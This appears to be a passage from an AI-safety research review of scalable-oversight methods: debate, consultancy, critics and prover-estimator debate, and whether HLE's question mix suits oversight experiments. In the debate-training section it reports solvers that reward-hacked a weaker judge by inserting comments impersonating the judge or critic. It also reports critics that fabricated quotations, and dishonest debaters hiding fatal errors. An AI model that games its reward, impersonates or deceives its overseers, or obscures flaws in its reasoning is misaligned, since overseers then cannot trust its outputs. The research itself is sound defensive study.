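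In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text or verified quotations. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Participants chose the statement they believed, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The instructions prohibited outside sources. The analysis included 507 human judges across five conditions, with 92 in basic debate and 80 in consultancy.

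| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% | 68% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% | 73% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, which alone is not clearly better than guessing. Their changes of mind are stronger evidence that the debate helped. Nineteen judges switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. If those 23 had ignored what they read, about 13 or 14 should have switched to the true statement, because more judges had started out wrong. Two other groups read debates before discussing the statements with other judges. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points after the reading, but neither gain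 was statistically significant. Across the three groups, the average gain was about 10 points and the final accuracy about 59%.

One pair of statements is about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned it, constraining an existing market. The false one is that the government supported exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. In one debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but any other judge has to rely on what the debaters say.

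The rules also required the dishonest debater to maintain a broader false position, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They might have been harder to beat if allowed to admit that Concorde flew.

Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, a change just short of statistical significance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models could probably recall most of the relevant facts already, so they had less to gain. This doesn't explain Gemma's large drop, which may have come from its weakness at evaluating arguments.

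Prior beliefs may matter for people too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, on which people often hold stronger views. Carro and colleagues report larger gains for human judges than that study did, but their judges started from lower accuracy.

Carro and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their task to specialist content rather than multi-step reasoning. They wrote the statements themselves, from sources they considered reliable, and did not have experts in each field verify them.

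### Did judges check facts or weigh arguments?

A judge can reach the right answer by confirming the facts behind it or by deciding which argument is more convincing. The experiments differed in how much checking they allowed.

| Experiment | What the judge could check | What the judge still had to trust or interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Their own knowledge, and whether the assistant was consistent | Most of the assistant's specialist facts |
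| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | Any passage in the story | Whether the parts they had not read changed its meaning |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat with GPT-3.5 | Whether GPT-3.5 was consistent | Most facts about law, medicine and Lojban |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | Anything they could find on the web | Whether those facts supported GPT-4's conclusion |
| Michael and colleagues | Highlighted quotations | What the quotations meant and what the debaters had left out |
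| Carro and colleagues | Their own knowledge | Nearly everything the debaters said |

Carro and colleagues' debate judges had to rely most on weighing arguments and ended at about 59% accuracy, while Michael and colleagues' judges could rely on verified quotations and reached 84%. One would expect this gap if judges' accuracy depends heavily on having facts they can check, but other differences between the studies could also explain it. Michael and colleagues' judges included experienced debaters, and they judged repeated sessions and saw the correct answer after each one, whereas Carro and colleagues' judges were online participants who saw a single debate.

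Being able to check facts did not always help. In Recchia and colleagues' study, people with web access often became more confident in wrong answers. An accurate quotation can also mislead if it doesn't support the claim. In one of Bowman and colleagues' published QuALITY conversations, the assistant claimed that a space patrol captain's distraction had allowed a pirate to escape. The passage it quoted as evidence describes the captain rereading a letter and ignoring a dancer, but doesn't mention an escape. A participant who only confirmed that the passage was in the story would have missed this.

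How an AI presents evidence can affect how well people use it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right on 60.5% and the people on 71.3%.

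Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of help with those 280 sentences. Search results and selected evidence improved their accuracy without making them rely too much on the AI. When people also saw the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence, they followed the verdict too often. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the fact-checker rated the sentences it was confident about and people with the evidence rated the rest. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and help that pointed them toward a verdict began to make them less accurate.

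## Can judges supervise an AI whose advantage is in reasoning?

Michael and colleagues gave debaters a story that the judge could not see. But an AI's advantage might instead be that it reasons better from material everyone can see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of debate in both situations, with AI models as judges.

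They converted nine question sets to a two-option format and sampled 128 questions from each. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA. In another five, the debaters and the judge saw only the question. These were MMLU, the standard GPQA, school mathematics problems, PrOntoQA (logic puzzles), and TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out common falsehoods. The ninth set added images that both the debaters and the judge could see.

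Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, who argued for three rounds with at most 150 words per turn. Four models served as judges, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the article.

| Judge | Debaters had a hidden article | Everyone saw the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
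| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference either (*p* = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had little or no benefit when no article was hidden from the judge. Even the result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, because four independent comparisons would have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05 if debate made no difference.

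Debate did beat consultancy on these questions, but consultancy is a weak baseline.

When the article was hidden from judges, much of the benefit probably came from giving them access to its text. Every judge did best when it could read the article. Kenton and colleagues also note that in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, verified quotations alone helped judges more than quotations combined with the debaters' arguments.

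### GPQA with and without an explanation

GPQA appears in both groups, so it seems to allow a comparison of the two situations on the same kind of question. In the hidden-article version, the article is an expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer. The debaters quote from it, and software marks which quotations are genuine. In the ordinary version, the debaters and the judge have only the question and its two options.

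The study can't show whether debate helped more on one version of GPQA than on the other. Its significance tests pool all the question sets in a group, so neither version has its own test. A sample of 128 questions would also reveal only a large effect. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two independent scores has a margin of about 12. Using the same questions in both conditions would narrow this somewhat.

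Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the explanation changes what the judge can see and also tells both debaters which answer is right. The honest debater can use an expert's argument, while the dishonest one has to argue against the text it is quoting. Without the explanation, the honest debater may be unable to explain why its answer is right, or may even have chosen a different one on its own. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right option on 84% of the questions in the five shared-text sets, and GPQA is among the hardest of these.

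The explanation also mixes facts with reasoning. Li and colleagues' rules would exclude it as a knowledge ingredient because it contains the answer and the steps leading to it. A quotation from it might give the judge a missing fact, a missing step or the answer. So the hidden-article version of GPQA isn't recall-bound, nor is the ordinary version purely reasoning-bound.

A cleaner experiment would give the debaters a list of the facts needed to answer each question and vary whether the judge could see the list. If debate still helped judges who saw the list, it would have to be helping them with the inference.

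### Hearing about a flaw and missing it

PrOntoQA comes closest to a pure test of reasoning. Each puzzle states all its premises, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion follows. The judge has to choose between a correct chain of reasoning and one in which some statements have been reversed. The judge needs no outside facts, so any failures are by definition reasoning-bound.

Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. On PrOntoQA, 11 of the 12 mistakes were logical errors by the judge. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it.

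Only one of the 12 TruthfulQA mistakes was an error of logic. In six, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question. The honest debater argued poorly in two, the judge was inattentive in two, and one was impossible to settle without outside information. These are small samples made up entirely of failures, and the judge was the same model as the debaters. Still, they illustrate how a judge may be unable to use a correct objection, a problem that debate does not automatically solve.

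Letting the judges write a chain of thought before the verdict either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the weaker judges followed their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters. Three rounds of debate were also no better than one.

The researchers then looked at cases where the AI had chosen which answer to defend, as it would in realistic training. Judges caught wrong choices much more often when an opponent argued against them than when a consultant argued alone, but they also rejected more of the right choices. Because 84% of the choices were right, it takes a gain of 5.25 points of accuracy on wrong choices to make up for each point lost on right ones (0.84/0.16 = 5.25). Where everyone saw the same text, the strongest judge was about as accurate overall with an opponent as without one, and weaker judges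 were less accurate with one.

### When a critic helps

Newer models have produced more encouraging results on harder reasoning problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer and argue for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model that could see the whole problem then judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. The puzzles test abstract reasoning and need little outside knowledge.

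The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer scores badly. The last column below shows how many points the score changed when a critic took part, compared with a proposer arguing alone.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved by the stronger model alone | Solved by the judge alone | Change with a critic |
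|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

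Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it judged the answers much better with a critic's help. The critic could point to a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule or, in the programming tasks, to an input that made the program fail. A judge can check such an objection even if it can't solve the problem, as with the voltages in the resistor cube.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims rather than just summarize them. Neither condition held for the two unsuccessful pairings. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer in 82% when the proposer argued alone, but only 31% when a critic took part. The three successful judges checked at least 91% of the time with a critic.

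Both conditions failed together, so five pairings can't show which one matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which adds a mathematics task, describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. This suggests that the judges benefited from having a flaw pointed out, but it gives little reason to think they could follow a long argument about one.

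### Training debaters against a weaker judge

These studies used debate only to evaluate answers, but the main purpose of debate is to provide rewards for training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early success with debate training on questions about QuALITY stories. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) applied it to competition-style mathematics, where the debaters and the judge saw the same problem.

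A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained to solve the problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging its solutions. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, and it reached 77.3% with rewards from an automatic answer checker. The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with a fallible judge and training with known answers. A more important difference appeared later in training. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one as the solver learned to fool the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. For example, when training was 30% complete, the solver without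 a critic was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic about 90% of the time.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this weaker judge, adding a rebuttal from the solver did help, making the solver nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique.

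Against the weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error, which could be a serious drawback on problems where the judge needs a long explanation.

Another experiment separated recognizing a wrong solution from convincing the judge that it is wrong. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may rarely have changed its verdict. They also note that the judge had to rule on the final answer. A judge that found a bad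 step might still have to solve the problem, because a flawed derivation can end in the right number.

Debate training does not always reduce reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which another team trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. The Qwen model could solve most of those problems before training, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

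All the judges in these experiments were AI models, and people may respond differently, as they did in the experiments by Carro and colleagues.

### Finding the bad step

A judge can reject a flawed solution without finding the flaw. It may know the right answer, dislike the style or guess. To tell these cases apart, researchers need solutions whose errors are already marked. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, provides such solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each long solution was correct or identified its errors, so a researcher can compare a judge's objection with the actual error.

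Suppose a judge rejects 80 of 100 flawed solutions but identifies the marked error in only 30. The other 50 rejections are correct but may depend on knowledge or habits that would not help with a harder problem. Comparing a debater's claims with the marked errors would also show whether a debater on the right side wins by exposing a real error or by making one up.

Recchia and colleagues tested leading models of the time as critics and found that the models' performance varied by dataset. On some tasks, experts did better than the best model. So a model that can find errors in one subject may still need a human expert's help in another.

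These results don't separate the ability to spot faulty reasoning from knowledge of the facts, because a marked error can be either a factual mistake or an invalid inference. For example, a Lojban solution may go wrong because of one mistranslated word, while a mathematical solution may use only true theorems and still draw an invalid conclusion. Researchers could apply the fact-supplying test to these errors by giving a judge the relevant facts and seeing which errors it still misses.

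The flaws in these datasets are serious enough to make the final answer wrong, so a judge who knows the correct answer can tell that a solution contains an error before reading it. Giving every judge the correct answer at the start would remove this advantage and leave only the task of locating the error.

Recchia and colleagues also describe a kind of expertise that may have no steps to check. A debater asked which word is most likely to come next in an unfinished document may make an excellent guess from thousands of patterns that it can't put into words. If another word is easier to defend, training through debate could reward the debater for choosing that one. The debater has no derivation to offer, so the judge's difficulty is neither a missing fact nor an inability to follow the reasoning.

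### Errors that neither debater can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which both the debaters and the judges were human. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no solution to it and thought it might seriously limit what debate could achieve.

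Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with prime numbers. In a small version of their example, a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime and splits the claim into ten parts: no number from 2 to 9 divides it, no number from 10 to 19 divides it, and so on up to 92. The parts stop there because a number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root. Nine parts are true, but the part about 80 to 89 is false because 8,633 = 89 × 97.

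The honest debater can show that 8,633 is not prime without finding either factor. If it were prime, dividing 2^8632 by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 7,020. With a number this small, the debater could also try every possible divisor. But nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two randomly chosen primes with hundreds of digits each, although testing whether such a number is prime is still fast. Both debaters would then know that one part of the argument is false, but neither could identify which part.

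In the original form of recursive debate, the dishonest debater splits a claim into parts, and the honest debater must choose one to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that part, and this continues until the judge can check a single small claim. If each claim has *q* parts and the debate lasts *d* rounds, an honest debater who chooses at random reaches the error with probability 1/*q*^*d*. With ten parts and three rounds, the probability is one in a thousand.

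Telling the judge that 89 divides 8,633 would settle the debate. But finding that fact is the hard part of the problem, and it is not a knowledge ingredient because it is specific to the question.

### Estimating instead of locating

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the honest debater no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses one part to continue with and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the one implied by its probabilities for the parts. The prover earns a reward in these rounds only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and larger errors earn more. The judge checks only the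 last, smallest claim.

In the example, the estimator can rate 8,633 as almost certainly not prime and give each of the ten parts a 10% chance of being false. If the prover can't locate the error either, it will probably choose a true part, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obscures the next round in the same way, that round's estimate will be off by about 1 point. The prover gains little from this, and it has already lost most of its initial reward by disagreeing with the estimator about the main claim.

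Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over questions, some estimator can do this well against any dishonest prover without vastly more computation. The result holds only if each claim has few parts, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten.

To be sure of winning, an honest prover must also be able to answer every part of its own argument correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only a small doubt about the whole. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the main claim must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a modest number.

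In their example of a stable argument, the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would mean reversing a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones. If each favorable study has probability *ε* of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability at most 4*ε*, so *ρ* is 4.

A long derivation is much less stable, because one bad step can ruin it. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ*^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting claims into parts. If each claim is split into three parts and needs all three to be true, *ρ* is 3. Seven rounds would then require about 3⁷, or 2,187, debates. The argument has the same number of smallest steps, so debate would take almost as much work as checking every step. If each claim needed only two of its three parts, *ρ* would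 be 1.5 for an argument whose parts were all true, and the number of debates would be about 17.

The protocol can therefore reject a correct argument that depends delicately on every step, even when both debaters know it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish correct arguments of this kind from incorrect ones. This makes the protocol better suited to combining many pieces of uncertain evidence than to checking a long proof.

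The protocol also has little experimental support so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran it from start to finish with language models on long-context reasoning tasks, and they report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem about the protocol that came from an earlier definition of stability.

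For mathematical claims, they suggest that debaters could write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and keep the protocol for less exact claims. The judge would no longer have to follow the proof, but someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

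## Are trivia-heavy question sets poor proxies for supervising superhuman reasoning?

Debate helped most reliably when judges could not see a text, and less reliably when everyone had the same problem in front of them. So success on a question set is weak evidence about oversight until we know what made the questions hard. GPQA's makers intended it for oversight research, and *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes their hope that it "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". The paper also lists GPQA with QuALITY as a common choice for such experiments. HLE's makers wanted to track what models can do, but researchers have begun using it to study oversight too. It is a useful test case because it openly mixes obscure facts with difficult mathematics.

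### How HLE's makers chose the questions

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, HLE's organizers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI describe, together with the HLE Contributors Consortium, how they collected the questions. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions that a computer could grade. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted.

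Contributors first had to try each question on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A text-only question with an exact answer passed only if six models got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 passing questions. After expert review, about 6,000 remained, from which the organizers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set. Reviewers did not have to verify every solution in full.

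The HLE organizers later looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it. They checked these by hand and removed any whose answers were easy to find online. Models scored about the same afterwards.

| Subject | Share of HLE |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% |
| Physics | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% |
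| Other | 9% |
| Chemistry | 7% |
| Engineering | 4% |

The organizers emphasized mathematics to test "deep reasoning skills", but they also accepted questions on very specific topics, such as "trivia and local customs". In their view, a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and knowledge of cutting-edge science, but would not by itself show that a model could do research independently or had reached artificial general intelligence.

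### A hummingbird's tail and a pair of tokens

One published HLE question describes a small oval bone in the tissue where a hummingbird's tail muscle attaches and asks how many paired tendons the bone supports. Someone who has dissected the bird or read the right anatomical description can answer at once. Hardly anyone else could work it out, so the question is recall-bound for almost everybody.

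A published computer science question, by contrast, describes two tokens on neighboring points of a network. At each step, one token, chosen at random, jumps to a random neighbor of the other token, possibly the point it already occupies. The task is to identify for which of five classes of network every allowed placement always becomes equally likely in the long run.

Suppose the token that stays still has *k* neighbors. The chance of any particular jump by the other token is 1/2 × 1/*k*, and the chance of the reverse jump is the same. So if all placements are equally likely at one step, they remain equally likely at the next. The tokens must also be able to get from any placement to any other. They can't if the network is in separate pieces, or if its points form two groups with links only between the groups. In the second case, each token stays in its starting group. In any other connected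 network, a loop with an odd number of links lets the tokens change groups. The right option is therefore connected networks that do not split into two such groups, which mathematicians call connected non-bipartite graphs.

A solver needs a few definitions and perhaps a standard theorem about random processes, but the rest is inference. The argument is also short enough that an overseer who could not have found it could still check it.

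### What survives when models must fail

All the models may fail a question because the inference is hard, because none of them can recall a rare fact it requires, or because the answer key is wrong, and the filter does not distinguish between these cases.

Suppose contributors submit 900 hard reasoning problems and 100 questions about very rare facts, and a question passes only if six models all fail it. If each model independently has a 30% chance of solving each reasoning problem, all six fail with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so about 106 reasoning problems pass. If no model knows the answers to 95 of the rare-fact questions, those pass too. Rare-fact questions then make up 10% of submissions but 47% of the questions that pass. In practice, models tend to fail on the same problems, so more reasoning problems would pass. Problems far beyond any model's ability would pass as easily as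 the rare-fact questions.

Wrong answer keys can accumulate in the same way. About 19% of the 70,000 attempts passed. If 3% of attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the questions sent to human reviewers. The organizers' final audit estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the public set, though an expert who disagrees may be mistaken.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on HLE's composition. The researchers took 144 text-only physics questions with exact answers and removed those that did not need several steps of physical reasoning. Some of the removed questions asked for the exponents of particular terms in little-known theories. The screen removed 31% of the questions, in a subject where one might expect calculation to dominate, and left 99. The researchers judged the official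 answer to be incorrect or physically defective in 16 of those 99.

The share of recall questions may be lower in mathematics and higher in biology or the humanities. HLE's breakdown is by subject rather than by kind of difficulty, so the overall balance is unclear. On this evidence, HLE contains a good deal of trivia, but "trivia-heavy" would be a poor description of the whole set.

### What the critics object to

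The best-known criticisms of HLE are not about supervising superhuman reasoning. The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"* reports several. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that a static test can't capture humanity's essence, the ability to evolve and take on previously unimaginable questions. Niels Rogge, an AI specialist, doubts that memorizing obscure facts is as valuable as developing practical abilities. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, would rather test how well a system could work as an intern.

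In *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney present The Decoder's paraphrase of Kambhampati as a direct quotation. They themselves object that benchmarks measure task performance rather than intelligence, that human and machine intelligence differ fundamentally, and that developers optimize their models for leaderboards.

*A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* asks which jobs a top scorer would be suited to, and suggests that the prizes may have encouraged obscure or trick questions. It also proposes scoring each question for the skills it requires, such as recall and logical deduction, based on the question writers' solutions. These scores would help oversight researchers choose questions, although such labels have the problems described earlier.

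None of these critics discusses oversight, and most of their objections don't apply to it. A model that would make a poor intern could still be useful in an oversight experiment, as long as it knows more than the judge and the judge faces the right kind of difficulty.

Oversight researchers have made a related claim, though not about HLE. Recchia and colleagues warn that a method's success may not carry over to complex real situations if the difficulty came from artificial limits on information or search. Carro and colleagues accept that their reliance on specialist content limits their results in a similar way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that hiding information leaves a judge's reasoning abilities intact. Such experiments therefore can't show how well a method makes up for weaker reasoning.

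In *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trying hidden texts before settling on physics puzzles, partly because the puzzles use concepts that judges find unfamiliar and confusing. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating cube displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. Solving this requires no rare fact, but the researchers found that puzzles like it still confused judges.

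Barnes and colleagues also rejected a question about how slinkies behave. Videos showed the right answer, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation for it. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater could only report what had been observed.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* defends hidden-text experiments. It grants that pairing a more capable debater with a less capable judge is probably closer to the situation overseers will eventually face, but suggests that hidden-text experiments plausibly have similar dynamics and were more likely to work with the models of the time. The argument from model ability is weaker now that models can debate hard puzzles and code. The suggestion of similar dynamics fits poorly with the results of Kenton and colleagues, who found that debate had little or no advantage over the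 judge answering alone on the tasks with no hidden article.

### The proxy argument

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that researchers use proxies because a method that lifts non-experts to expert level might also help experts get reliable superhuman answers. This inference holds only to the extent that the difficulty non-experts face resembles the difficulty experts face.

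A question set is a good proxy for comparing methods if the method that does best on it also does best on the target task. A set of recall-bound questions may not meet this condition. A judge assessing an answer about the hummingbird mainly needs the AI to quote a source that the judge can check. A method that rewards quoting sources would therefore do well on a set of such questions. It would help much less with a derivation of several hundred steps in which every cited theorem is real but one step doesn't follow.

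The invented figures below show how the wrong method could win. They give the percentage of correct verdicts by judges using each method.

| Method | Recall-bound items | Reasoning-bound items | Question set, 70% recall-bound | Target task, 20% recall-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting sources | 90% | 55% | 79.5% | 62% |
| A critic that checks steps | 70% | 75% | 71.5% | 74% |

Quoting sources performs better on the question set but worse on the target task. With these figures, the ranking changes when recall-bound items make up half the total. Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting results for recall-bound and reasoning-bound items separately, if they could sort them reliably.

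The argument applies only where the AI can cite a source, and HLE includes, by design, some knowledge from contributors' own experiments that is hard to verify in the literature. A judge may have no way to confirm those answers. Other items have very obscure sources. During HLE's audits, reviewers sometimes confirmed an answer by finding something others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. If an AI can name the paper, the judge can skip most of the search.

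Yeadon and colleagues' main experiment comes close to testing the argument, although they designed it to answer a different question. They had three leading models solve 79 of the screened physics questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Physicists and AI models helped identify the first false step, if any, in each. Of these solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Eight models then acted as monitors and tried to identify the solutions that contained an error, both with and without access to a trusted correct answer.

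A monitor's score was the average of the share of flawed solutions it flagged and the share of sound ones it passed, with chance at 0.5. The trusted answer raised the monitors' mean score from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, which the monitors flagged 30 percentage points more often. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the flagging rate changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). A rule that ignored the reasoning and only compared final answers would have scored 0.888, since it would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions with no false alarms.

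Flagging also fell by 66 points when monitors were told that a solution's wrong answer was the known correct one, compared with when they were given the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error without a reference answer. Monitors passed only 2 of those solutions when given the true answer, but 98 when given the false one.

A trusted piece of outside information can therefore make a monitor look much better without helping it detect bad reasoning behind a right answer. This supports the mechanism in the proxy argument, but a final answer reveals more than a cited fact would. The group of 24 is also small, and only two of its errors seriously undermined the argument for the answer. The trusted answer did help monitors find the first false step, which they identified in 38% of flawed solutions with it and 26% without it.

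### How well do the replies work?

About 1,025 of HLE's 2,500 questions are mathematical, so the set is not all trivia, and researchers could use the mathematics alone. But HLE questions have short final answers, and an experiment that scores only the verdict on the answer can miss bad reasoning. Mathematics may also be unusually easy to supervise. Barnes and colleagues avoided questions with much formal working because they were fairly confident that debate would handle formal mathematics, and they wanted to study fuzzier reasoning. The mathematical questions therefore make HLE a better test of a model's reasoning, but they may be a poor guide to supervising arguments that nobody can formalize.

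Real expertise mixes facts and inference. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), list missing domain knowledge and limited cognitive capacity as separate reasons why people may answer badly. Yet their example of missing knowledge, whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, also requires judgment about how medicine and law apply to the case. A published HLE chemistry question also mixes the two. It asks for the types of the three steps by which a long molecule folds into a compound related to endiandric acid. A chemist might remember this reaction, or count the electrons involved and apply the rules for such reactions.

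This is a good reason not to build a proxy entirely from logic puzzles, but a weaker reason to use a set in which some questions need only a fact and others only an inference. A method could handle both kinds of question and still fail when a judge has to notice that one misremembered rule has undermined a long derivation.

Another possible reply is that a method that fails on facts is unlikely to be safe anywhere else. At best, this makes recall-bound items useful for ruling methods out, since passing them would not show that a method works on long arguments. But they could also rule out a useful method, since debate might fail on the slinky question, where neither side can explain the answer, and still work well on the ice cube question. Failure on facts counts most against a method intended for tasks full of unfamiliar facts.

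Rein, who led the work on GPQA, argues that a benchmark's validity matters more than an error-free answer key. By validity he means whether its results predict how models will perform on the tasks people care about. He suggests that if experts agree with the key on 74% of questions, one can treat 74% as the ceiling and ignore differences above it.

The same reasoning largely holds for comparing oversight methods. Suppose judges choose between two answers, and the key marks the wrong one as correct on a share *e* of the questions. If a method leads judges to the truth with probability *p* on every question, its measured accuracy is

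*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

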